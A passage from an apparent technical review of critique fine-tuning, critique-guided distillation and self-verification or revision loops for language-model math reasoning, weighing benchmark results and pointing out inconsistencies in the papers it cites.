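The argument about probability limits does not apply to CFT, since supervised training has no such limits. Memorised tests and unfamiliar templates could affect any method, including CFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12.6 points from imitating GPT-4o's answers, compared with 19.3 from CFT, so about two thirds of the gain did not need critiques.

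Memorization cannot explain all of CFT's gains on this model, however. The largest was 28.7 points on Minerva-Math, where Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete only one of 272 problems when given the first 60% of its text. Even this gain might not reflect new ability, because *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) lists Minerva-Math among the tests where scores shifted most under uninformative rewards. Comparisons between training targets on the same model are better evidence that critiques help than the total gain, and a result on Qwen alone is weak evidence.

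### Loss of instruction-following

CFT can also damage abilities that the mathematics tests do not measure. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 76.9% to 55.6% after CFT on GPT-4o's critiques. The model also lost 4.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, but its coding score hardly changed. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's IFEval score rose instead, from 26.6% to 33.5%.

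These results are compatible. Llama had already learned to follow instructions before CFT and could lose some of that ability, whereas Qwen was a base model and had little of it to lose. Llama still followed far more instructions than Qwen after CFT, although Llama had declined and Qwen had improved. Qwen's improvement was not specific to training on critiques, since the three versions of SFT also raised its score, to between 31.5% and 32.8%.

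Part of what Llama lost was the habit of answering in the format the user asked for, which Kapusuzoglu and colleagues call output-format drift. In one example they print, the model had to put "True" or "False" in a box to say whether multiplying 2 × 2 matrices by a certain fixed matrix is an isomorphism, a linear map that loses no information and reaches every output. After CFT, the model correctly argued that the map is an isomorphism because the fixed matrix has an inverse. But it ended with "Conclusion: right", the closing phrase of the training critiques, and never filled in the box, so an automatic grader would mark the answer wrong.

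Kapusuzoglu and colleagues blame the critique target, and they support this with a good comparison in which SFT on a teacher's answers left Llama's IFEval score at 77.5%. The amount of training may also have contributed, so a shorter run might do less damage. They updated the model after every 64 examples, or about 780 times for 50,000 critiques. Wang and colleagues updated after every 512, or about 98 times, and their mathematics scores had levelled off after 30 updates. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each update) to the value in the original study, Llama's average over six tests after CFT dropped from 39.3% to 30.1%, far below the 39.0% it had scored before CFT.

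### Critique-Guided Distillation

If the trouble is that the model learns to write critiques when users want answers, one remedy is to move the critique from the target into the prompt. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' own method, Critique-Guided Distillation (CGD), does this. The model in training is the student, and the data come from four steps:

1. The student answers a question x, giving y.
2. The teacher reads x and y and writes a critique c.
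3. The teacher reads x, y and c and writes a revised answer ŷ.
4. After repeating this for every question, the researchers train the student to write ŷ when it sees the other three texts.

The loss to minimise is the average of

−log P(ŷ | x, y, c; θ)

At test time, the student receives only x, so CGD has the same gap between training and testing as CFT. But CGD's training target is an answer, so training doesn't teach the student to end with a verdict.

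In one training example, the task is to find the mass of nitride ions containing 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons. The student divides by seven electrons per atom and gets 80 grams. The critique points out that a nitride ion has gained three electrons and so has ten, and the revised answer is 5.6 grams. The student also made an arithmetic slip that multiplied the result by ten. The revised answer avoids this slip even though the critique never mentions it, so the training target can correct errors that the critique leaves out.

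The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics tests after one pass through the training data. Most models were trained on 100,000 WebInstruct questions. The Qwen row includes AIME 2024 instead of GSM8K.

| Starting model | No fine-tuning | SFT, teacher's answers | CFT | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.7 | 41.5 | 46.9 |
| S1.1-3B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
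| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 26.2 | – | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 30.5 | – | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | – | 42.2 | 49.0 |

Two of these averages differ from the paper's because the printed averages do not match the scores they summarise. The paper gives 35.4 for the untrained S1.1-3B, which inflates CGD's gain on that model from 6.4 points to 10.7. It also gives 46.9 for CFT on Qwen, which is too high.

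CGD beat CFT on all five models. On Qwen, the gap is 6.8 points when both methods use the same teacher, S1.1-32B, and 1.5 points when each has a stronger teacher (GPT-4o for CFT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for CGD). On Llama, more than half of CGD's lead over CFT comes from six questions on the 40-question AMC. Without AMC, CGD leads CFT by 3.1 points and SFT on the teacher's answers by 1.6. CGD also kept Llama's IFEval score at 76.1%, close to its starting score.

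Training took about 8 GPU-hours, and generating the critiques and revised answers took about 40 more. According to the paper, a CGD model takes no more compute to run than one trained by SFT, because it answers in a single pass. But its answers on AIME 2024 averaged 2,110 words, against 477 for the untrained Llama, and longer answers take more compute. The trained model solved five of the 30 problems on its first attempt, and the untrained one solved one. With 32 attempts each, the trained model solved 37.8% of the problems at least once and the untrained one 36.7%. So most of the gain on this test came from needing fewer attempts on problems the untrained model could already solve. On AIME 2025 a larger gap remained after 32 attempts (20.0% against 12.2%), though the untrained model's score varied a lot between runs.

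To predict which models would benefit, the researchers also measured how much adding a critique to the prompt shrinks the gradient, the size of the change that training would make. The reduction was 31.0% for Mixtral, 14.6% for Llama and 10.8% for OLMo, and the gains from CGD were 5.2, 5.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. The measure is not yet a reliable predictor, because they tested only three models and Llama gained more than Mixtral despite a smaller reduction.

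### Does the student use the critique?

CGD's target is a good answer from a stronger model, so the student might improve without using the critique. To test this, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues took about 10,000 problems and varied the critiques while keeping the student's answers and the targets fixed. One copy of Llama was trained with the real critiques, another with critiques of unrelated problems, and a third with the same sentence every time, stating that the answer was incorrect. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

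| Critique in the prompt | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real critique | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Fixed sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

The content of the critique makes a fairly small difference. The untrained model scored 50.6% on MATH-500, so 3.4 of the 4.9 points gained came without any useful critique. The scores for the real critiques and the fixed sentence differ by two questions on AMC and little more than one on AIME. On GSM8K, all three copies scored about the same as the untrained model.

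Leaving out the critique altogether seems to hurt more. The paper reports a relative drop of "up to 114%" on AMC, but a score can't fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that the score with critiques was 114% higher than the score without them. That fits a fall from 37.5% to 17.5%, which would put the model below its untrained score of 22.5%. A student that sees its own flawed answer without a critique may learn less than one that sees only the question.

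Training on critiques that confirmed right answers helped, as did training on critiques that corrected wrong ones. With 25,000 examples, average accuracy was 38.6% when all the student's answers were right, 36.8% when all were wrong and 39.9% with an even mix. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest that the mix teaches the student to judge whether a critique is valid. In a few case studies, they gave the models a nonsensical critique at test time. The trained model ignored it and solved the problem, while the untrained model went wrong. These case studies are the closest the paper comes to testing revision, but they are too few to establish a fix rate or a break rate. All the benchmark results are first-pass accuracy, and the paper does not test repeated revision.

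### An earlier version: Constitutional AI

Training on the revised answer and leaving critiques out at test time goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. Their method has a supervised stage, which resembles CGD, followed by reinforcement learning.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then asked the same model to say what was harmful about each answer and to rewrite it. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, and in its rewrite it advised the user against it. The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times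 for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random to guide both.

They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. In the notation used for CGD, this training raises P(ŷ | x; θ). Neither the prompt nor the target includes the first answer or the critique, so the model trains on the task it later performs. One model wrote the answers, critiques and revisions, so there was no stronger teacher. People who compared the results found the new model less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful model it learned from.

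Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a separate model trained on human preferences. Harmlessness rose with every round, but when the researchers read the texts, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were less obvious. They also warn that high scores from this model are less reliable. Helpfulness fell as the revisions went on. A break rate is hard to define for harmful requests because they have no single correct answer, but the loss of helpfulness is a similar drawback.

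Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, with no critique. Smaller models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made hardly any difference. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. This is probably because the revision request already specified what to remove. A student correcting a wrong solution to a mathematics problem gets no such hint unless the critique supplies it.

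## When a critique-trained model checks and redoes its own answers

The CFT gains described so far are all in first answers. Wang and colleagues also had their best model, the CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, critique its own answers and try again. They found that this "consistently underperformed" direct inference and left it out of their final method. The results, reported in a few pages of an appendix, support a weaker conclusion than theirs.

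### The two procedures

In the single-pass version, the model gets one prompt to solve the problem step by step, critique its solution, and correct it if it finds errors. The model writes all of this as one continuous text, so the solution and the critique are both in its context when it writes the correction.

The two-stage version uses two separate prompts:

1. The model receives the question and writes a solution.
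2. The model receives the question and that solution, and writes a critique ending in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".
3. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops and the solution becomes the final answer.
4. If the verdict is "incorrect", the model goes back to step 1. The loop stops after the eighth solution whatever the verdict, so the final answer can be one that the model has just rejected.

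Wang and colleagues ran both versions at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so it answers a given prompt the same way every time. Higher temperatures give more varied answers. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

| Test | Temperature | Direct inference | Single-pass | Two-stage |
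|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0 | 80.2 | – | – |
| MATH | 0.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| MATH | 0.3 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| MATH | 0.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| Minerva-Math | 0 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Minerva-Math | 0.1 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| Minerva-Math | 0.3 | 37.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| Minerva-Math | 0.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 34.6 |

### How much of the loss is due to temperature

The best two-stage score is 2.3 points below the best direct score on MATH and 4.1 points below it on Minerva-Math. Most of this gap comes from temperature rather than self-critique, since raising the temperature from 0 to 0.1 lowers the direct inference score by 1.4 points on MATH and 3.4 on Minerva-Math.

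At equal temperatures, the two-stage loop scores 0.6 to 1.7 points below direct inference on MATH. On Minerva-Math, it scores 0.7 and 2.3 points lower at the two lower temperatures and 0.5 points higher at the highest. Minerva-Math has only 272 problems, so 0.5 points is about one problem and 2.3 points is about six. On MATH, both procedures score below direct inference at all three temperatures, which suggests a small but real loss.

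Someone who only wants the most accurate answers should still follow Wang and colleagues and use direct inference at temperature 0. The comparison at equal temperatures is useful for judging whether the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The two-stage loop needs a temperature above zero. At 0, the model would respond to a rejection by producing the same answer from the same prompt, up to eight times, and the loop would score exactly what direct inference scores. A fairer test would generate the first answer at 0 and raise the temperature only for the retries. The single-pass version could have run at 0 throughout. The appendix gives no results for either setup. The choice of model also slightly favours direct inference, since the team picked this saved version for its score on MATH-500, presumably without self-critique.

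Wang and colleagues blame temperature for a different reason, arguing that the randomness compounds from one iteration to the next. They point out that the single-pass score on MATH falls from 77.2% to 73.5% as the temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.6. But the randomness doesn't seem to compound, because direct inference, which has no iterations, falls by a similar amount over the same range. It loses 3.6 points, against 3.7 for the single pass and 3.3 for the two-stage loop. On Minerva-Math, direct inference falls the most of the three.

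### The critique as a filter

Another of their explanations is that the model often fails to address the specific errors it has found when it writes a new solution. According to the printed prompts, the model has no chance to address them in the two-stage loop, because after it rejects an answer, it gets a prompt with only the question, without the old answer or the critique. The new answer is therefore a fresh attempt rather than a revision, and the critique only determines whether an answer is kept.

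The single-pass version does test revision guided by a critique, but Wang and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final answers. The model may therefore have made correct solutions wrong while revising them, or it may have written worse first solutions because the prompt asked for several things at once.

What the two-stage loop can achieve follows from how well the model filters its answers. Let *a* be the share of attempts that are right, *p* the probability that the model accepts a right answer, and *q* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose *a* = 0.80, *p* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.80. Out of 100 attempts, the model accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. So 72 of the 88 accepted answers are right, or 81.8%. In general:

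accuracy among accepted answers = *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

The model makes a new attempt for each of the 12 rejected answers. If each new attempt has the same chance of being right, 81.8% of those the model accepts will also be right, and with unlimited retries this is the accuracy of the whole loop. The limit of eight attempts hardly matters, since a single retry already brings accuracy to 81.6%.

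Subtracting *a* gives the gain over direct inference:

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*p* − *q*) / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

If the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often (*p* = *q*), the gain is zero however many times it tries. A critic that rejects nine answers in ten is then as useless as one that accepts nine in ten, and it takes far more compute. If *p* is lower than *q*, filtering lowers accuracy. Large gains require an accurate critic. To get from 80% to 90% accuracy, the model must accept right answers 2.25 times as often as wrong ones, for instance 90% of the right and 40% of the wrong.

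The same numbers give a fix rate and a break rate for the whole loop. The loop fixes a wrong answer when the model rejects it (probability 0.20) and later settles on a right one (0.818), so the fix rate ρ is about 16.4%. It breaks a right answer when the model rejects it (0.10) and settles on a wrong one (0.182), so the break rate δ is about 1.8%. At 80% accuracy, the loop adds less than two points, even though the fix rate is nine times the break rate.

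### One problem, two wrong verdicts

Wang and colleagues print two critiques of the model's attempts at the same problem. Chandra has four bowls, each a different colour, and four glasses in the same four colours. The task is to find how many pairings of one bowl and one glass are possible. The example pairing in the problem is a blue bowl and a yellow glass. The answer is 4 × 4 = 16.

In one attempt, the model required each bowl to go with the glass of its own colour and concluded that there is only one pairing. This contradicts the example in the question, and even the model's own rule would allow four pairings. In its critique, the model repeated this conclusion and accepted the answer.

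In the other attempt, the model multiplied four by four and got 16. The critique described the calculation as correct but rejected the solution on the grounds that it assumed a bowl can only go with a glass of its own colour. Only the attempt that the model had accepted made that mistake.

If the model first answers 16 and rejects it, it may next answer 1, accept that and stop, so the loop replaces a right answer with a wrong one. More critiquing would not help on a problem like this, because the filter is more likely to accept the wrong answer than the right one. Wang and colleagues chose the two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such verdicts are, and the appendix gives no values for *p* or *q*.

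The model may have picked up the habit of rejecting right answers from its teacher, GPT-4o. One of GPT-4o's faulty training critiques concerns an argument about random points on a high-dimensional sphere. The stored answer correctly explains that the argument is flawed because it does not pick the two points independently and uniformly. GPT-4o wrote that this was on the right track but could be clearer, restated the same point, and gave the verdict "wrong". The critique of the answer 16 also finds fault with the explanation of a correct result.

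### When some questions are harder than others

The filter formula unrealistically assumes that every question is equally hard and that *p* and *q* are the same for all of them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a simple model with two kinds of task, easy and hard. Dividing questions the same way shows what goes wrong when the formula's assumptions don't hold.

Suppose the model always gets 70 of 100 questions right and has a one in three chance on each attempt at the other 30, so its first-pass accuracy is again 80%. With *p* = 0.90 and *q* = 0.80 on every question, filtering doesn't change accuracy on the 70 easy questions and raises it from 33.3% to 36.0% on the 30 hard ones. Overall accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points to 80.8%, less than half the predicted gain.

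Now suppose the model's judgement is also worse on the hard questions. It accepts 80% of wrong answers there but only 60% of right ones, as it might if it were convinced of the wrong method. On the easy questions it accepts 94% of its answers. Averaged over all questions, it still accepts about 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. But filtering now lowers accuracy to 27.3% on the hard questions and to 78.2% overall. Applying the formula to the averages predicts a gain of 1.8 points, but the true result is a loss of 1.8 points.

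This is roughly as large as the losses on MATH. Uneven difficulty alone cannot cause a loss, because no question gets worse if the model accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones on every question (*p* > *q*). So if the two-stage loop's losses at equal temperatures are not due to chance, the model must accept wrong answers more readily than right ones on some questions, as it did with the bowls and glasses.

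Measurements on other models confirm that the formula overestimates success. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers MATH problems correctly on 27% of attempts on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

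Iyengar also tested eight language models as judges of another model's answers to MATH-500. The judges accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so they were much better at telling the two apart than the critic in the worked example. About 78% of the answers were right, so the formula predicts 87% accuracy among the accepted ones. The measured accuracy after filtering was about 81%. Asking nine times and taking the majority verdict changed the result by less than half a point, since the judges often made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

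### How models judge their own answers

Those judges assessed other models' work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared this with self-checking, using 37 models and nine tests. They prompted each model to judge solutions, without any critique training. They used the filter formula to predict how much each pairing of solver and judge would gain, and checked the predictions on 144 pairings with a loop almost identical to the two-stage one. The solver tried up to ten times, stopping when the judge accepted an answer, and kept its last attempt if the judge accepted none. Pairings with higher predicted gains gained more, so the formula is useful for ranking critics even where it overstates what they achieve.

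Models gained least when they judged their own answers, and better solvers did not gain more. Judging became more accurate overall as models improved, but better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that the gains are limited partly because recent reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to catch. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation fits the CFT model less well, because that model comes from the Qwen2.5 generation, where Lu and colleagues still found some benefit from self-checking.

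*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found the same leaning towards acceptance. The odds that a model misjudged its own answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This ratio alone does not show whether filtering out the answers a model rejects would help. If a model accepts 90% of its right answers, a ratio of 56 implies that it also accepts roughly 86% of its wrong ones. If 80% of its answers were right to begin with, keeping only the accepted ones would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

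How the loop presents an answer could also matter. Tsui found that models correct planted errors more often in a user's text than in their own, and the gap was still 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than the open ones in the main experiment. The two-stage prompt presents the model's answer as "the following solution", as if someone else had written it, while in the single pass the answer is part of the model's own text. The two-stage version scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but it also allowed seven retries while the single pass allowed one correction, so the presentation may not be the reason.

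### Did critique training improve the model's judgement?

Wang and colleagues ran the loop only on the CFT model, not on the untrained model or one trained by ordinary SFT, so their results can't show whether CFT made the model a better judge of its own answers. CFT could have widened the difference between *p* and *q* considerably and still left it too small for the loop to help.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, made this comparison for a different kind of training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions, with a reward for verdicts that matched the answer key and none for solving problems. Half of the solutions in each batch were wrong, so always answering "correct" would not be a good strategy.

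As with CFT, first answers improved. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the models trained as judges scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from smallest to largest, while the same models trained to solve the problems scored 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The judges also wrote shorter solutions, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart.

Chen and colleagues then had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answer each question many times. They compared a plain majority vote with one that also used the model's verdicts on its own answers. The figures are the percentage points the verdicts added.

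| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva-Math | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 | 0.0 |
| To solve problems | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| To judge its own solutions | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +3.4 |

The benefit is small, at one more question on AIME and six more on MATH-500. But the other two models' verdicts were useless or harmful, which suggests that training can improve a model's judgement of its own work.

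CFT differs from this method in ways that could explain its weaker result. The CFT model learned to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques, some of which were wrong, and the verdict was only a few words at the end of each. The answers it critiqued came from WebInstruct, so it never practised on its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained another version on critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers. That version would have been the natural one to test in the loop, but they report only its first-pass accuracy.

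*Double-Checker* (2025) trains the model to write a better answer after reading a critique, which neither of the previous methods does. It reports gains from a single round of critique and revision and contrasts them with an earlier result in which a round lowered accuracy.

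## Whether training on corrected attempts teaches correction

CFT trains a model on critiques of flawed answers but never on revisions. If that is why the CFT model did badly when it revised its own work, training on records of mistakes that a model later corrected should help. In *Think Twice*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 100,000 records of repeated answering, and its second answers got slightly worse. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied how much correction the training text contained, and nearly all the improvement was in first answers.

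### Answering again without a critique

Tian and colleagues began with untrained re-answering. The model receives the original question, then "The assistant's previous answer is", the old answer, and "please re-answer". The prompt leaves out the reasoning behind the old answer, in the hope that the model will work through the problem afresh. It does not ask for a critique or a verdict. (A 2026 reinforcement learning method called ThinkTwice is a different work.)

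The team tried this on five long-reasoning models and four tests: AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. All five models improved, by 1.0 to 1.8 points on average. QwQ-32B scored 76.6% on its first answers, 78.0% on its second, 78.3% on its third and 78.7% on its fourth. These small gains are probably real, because the team sampled 32 answers to each AIME question and four or eight to each question on the other tests.

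Asking the same question again without the old answer, and keeping the new one, would leave expected accuracy unchanged, so including the old answer in the prompt must help. Perhaps the model checks its work more carefully when its new result disagrees with the old one. But QwQ-32B's four answers took three times as many tokens as its first answer alone, and the study does not compare them with a majority vote over three independent answers. Showing a model its old work can also hurt its next attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small programming models often reproduced nearly the same program after seeing their last one. Asking them to reflect on the failure first reduced the repetition, but with reflection the smallest model still scored 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts, and the largest only matched its score from fresh attempts while writing 2.5 times as much.

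*Double-Checker* reruns the re-answering prompt on two of the same models. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 51.1% to 53.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.3% to 68.9% for the 32-billion one. Much of this comes from GPQA, without which the gains are 1.8 and 2.5 points. The smaller model's first answers on GPQA scored 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options, which suggests that many were unfinished or unreadable to the grader. A second attempt can fix those problems without better reasoning.

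### Fine-tuning on re-answers

Tian and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 attempt hard mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, retrying each task until its answer was correct. They used the results to fine-tune AM-32B, which they had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| AM-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
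|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before fine-tuning | 72.8 | 96.2 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 72.4 |
| Second answer, before fine-tuning | 76.7 | 97.2 | 62.8 | 60.2 | 74.2 |
| Second answer, after fine-tuning | 75.9 | 97.0 | 63.0 | 57.9 | 73.5 |

About three quarters of the drop from 74.2% to 73.5% comes from LiveCodeBench, where the fine-tuned model's second answers were slightly worse than the original model's first ones. On the other three tests, fine-tuning made almost no difference.

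Tian and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They do not report the fine-tuned model's first-pass accuracy, so the table can't show whether training changed its first answers, its revisions or both. One possible reason for the poor result is that AM-32B had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 and had little more to gain from the same teacher. Another is that the examples were meant to teach the model to correct wrong answers. If most of them start from a wrong answer, the model may learn that any earlier answer in its prompt is probably wrong, which would raise the break rate δ along with the fix rate ρ. With 72.4% of first answers right, ρ has to be more than 2.6 times δ for a round of revision to raise accuracy.

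Tian and colleagues describe fine-tuning on only answers and re-answers, with no written critiques, although *Double-Checker* describes the data as "100K self-critique examples". Their result is therefore weak evidence about training a model to critique an answer and then revise it.

### Reflection inside a single trace

Long-reasoning models write a reasoning trace before their final answer. In it, they often reach an answer and then check it or try another method, so researchers can study correction within a single trace.

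Kang and colleagues had another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and list every line that gave a candidate answer, meaning any answer to the question, right or wrong. If the answer should be the last three digits of N and a line gives N = 123456, gpt-oss-120b records 456, but it doesn't do calculations longer than that. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 sampled candidates.

Everything after the first candidate answer counts as reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the previous and next candidates are both right, or if both give the same wrong answer. It is corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. The remaining reflections change a right answer to a wrong one or replace a wrong answer with a different wrong answer.

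Across eight models and five mathematics tests, over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first candidate answers. Reflection used a reported 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but the token counts in the paper's appendix give 15% to 41%.

The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is. A model that is right 80% of the time at its first candidate ought to confirm it most of the time, and these models also tend to recheck easy answers more than hard ones. Qwen3-8B produced 6.9 candidates per trace on MATH-500 and only 3.7 on AIME 2025. The share of first errors that reflection removes is a more informative measure. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, so reflection removed nearly a fifth of its errors, and across the eight models the share ranges from 7% to 19%. When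 the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, they saved 30% of the tokens and lost 3.8 points of accuracy, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had added.

However, some of the gain may come from how it was measured. Averaged over the eight models, reflection added 6.0 points on OlympiadBench and 3.8 on MATH-500, but only 0.6 on AIME 2024. AIME answers are whole numbers, but answers on the other two tests can be formulas or lists of values. An incomplete first candidate would count as wrong until the model wrote it out in full.

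Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, also found that later solutions in a trace seldom repair a wrong first one. Their figures give a fix rate of about 5% to 8% on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA Diamond. But for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they report almost three right answers spoiled for every wrong one repaired, whereas Kang and colleagues found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model and test. Kang and colleagues' result is easier to trust because it compares the first candidate with the model's final answer over all traces. Jiang and colleagues compare the first solution with the later ones and leave out the cases where both were right.

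Neither analysis counts mistakes that a model catches before it reaches any answer, and these may be the ones it corrects best. In another test, Jiang and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-8B to point out an error from early in its trace. The model properly repaired the error 67% of the time while it was still on its first solution, but about 5% of the time once it had moved on to later solutions, when it mostly changed the wording and kept the same faulty logic. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines reflection as finding the first invalid step in a trace, which a model can do without having an answer. By that definition, Kang and colleagues measured only the last part of reflection.

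Revising within a trace also differs from revising in a separate round, where the model starts again from a finished answer. In Kang and colleagues' traces, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell 1.2 points between its first candidate answer and its final one. Its score on the same test rose 1.5 points when Tian and colleagues prompted it to answer again without seeing its old reasoning. Both changes are small, but they suggest that results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

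### Training on more reflection and on real corrections

Kang and colleagues then tested what a model learns from reflection in its training data. They took traces in which DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B had reached the right answer and repeated it more than six times. They cut each trace after each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model write a final answer from that point. This gave six datasets, one for each cutoff, which they trimmed to 28 million tokens each. Because later cutoffs leave longer traces, the dataset cut at the sixth candidate covered half as many questions as the one cut at the first.

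They used these datasets to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. First candidates accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per answer. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, and reflection contributed a larger share of it, 1.15 points.

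This resembles the CFT result, where training a model to assess answers improved its first attempts. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection shows the model several ways to solve a problem. But every shortened trace ended on a correct answer, so nearly all the extra reflection confirmed that answer. A model can't learn much about correcting mistakes from text that contains hardly any examples of it.

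To address this, they next found two Qwen3-8B traces for each of about 6,000 problems, one with a real correction and one that was right throughout. They then built five training sets with different proportions of the two kinds. The fix rate here is the probability that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong, so it covers a single reflection and not a whole round. All figures are percentages.

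| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama fix rate | Llama accuracy | Qwen fix rate | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 44.1 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 4.6 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 43.1 |
| 75 | 5.0 | 25.6 | 4.3 | 44.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 3.6 | 44.1 |

A higher proportion of corrective traces did not consistently raise the fix rate, and Qwen's was lowest when every training trace contained a correction. Both models did learn from the traces, as their scores rose a lot from 7.9% for Llama and 35.3% for Qwen before fine-tuning. The table omits their fix rates before fine-tuning, so training on either kind of trace, corrections or confirmations, might have raised them.

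Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in two models trained by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. After training, first candidate answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution from reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

The corrective traces might have been poor training data for two reasons. They contained Qwen3-8B's mistakes, which may not be the ones Llama or Qwen2.5 makes. The models also learned to reproduce the whole trace, including the mistake, whereas in CFT the flawed answer appears only in the prompt.

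Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, avoided both problems. They collected wrong attempts by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and had GPT-5.6-Sol mark an error in each and write an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the model, given a worked solution, then continued from the error to a right answer. The researchers trained the original model only on the continuation. Updates on these examples replaced a quarter, half or all of the updates in another training method.

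The more corrections the model trained on, the better it predicted corrections for new problems. But when they had to continue from an error by themselves, all three versions trained on corrections did worse than the model trained without them. Training on corrections alone also lowered average accuracy on five competition tests, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger, compared with their scores before training. The test of recovery used only 25 and 20 questions, and the models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so there was little room to improve.

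Another experiment by Qiu and Agarwal suggests why learning from corrections is hard. With the worked solution in view, the Qwen3 models recovered from 74.5–88.5% of marked errors. Yet when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, they flagged only 13.0–25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the worked solution. The models could reach the right answer by following the worked solution without noticing where the attempt had gone wrong, and corrections written that way may teach little about finding errors.

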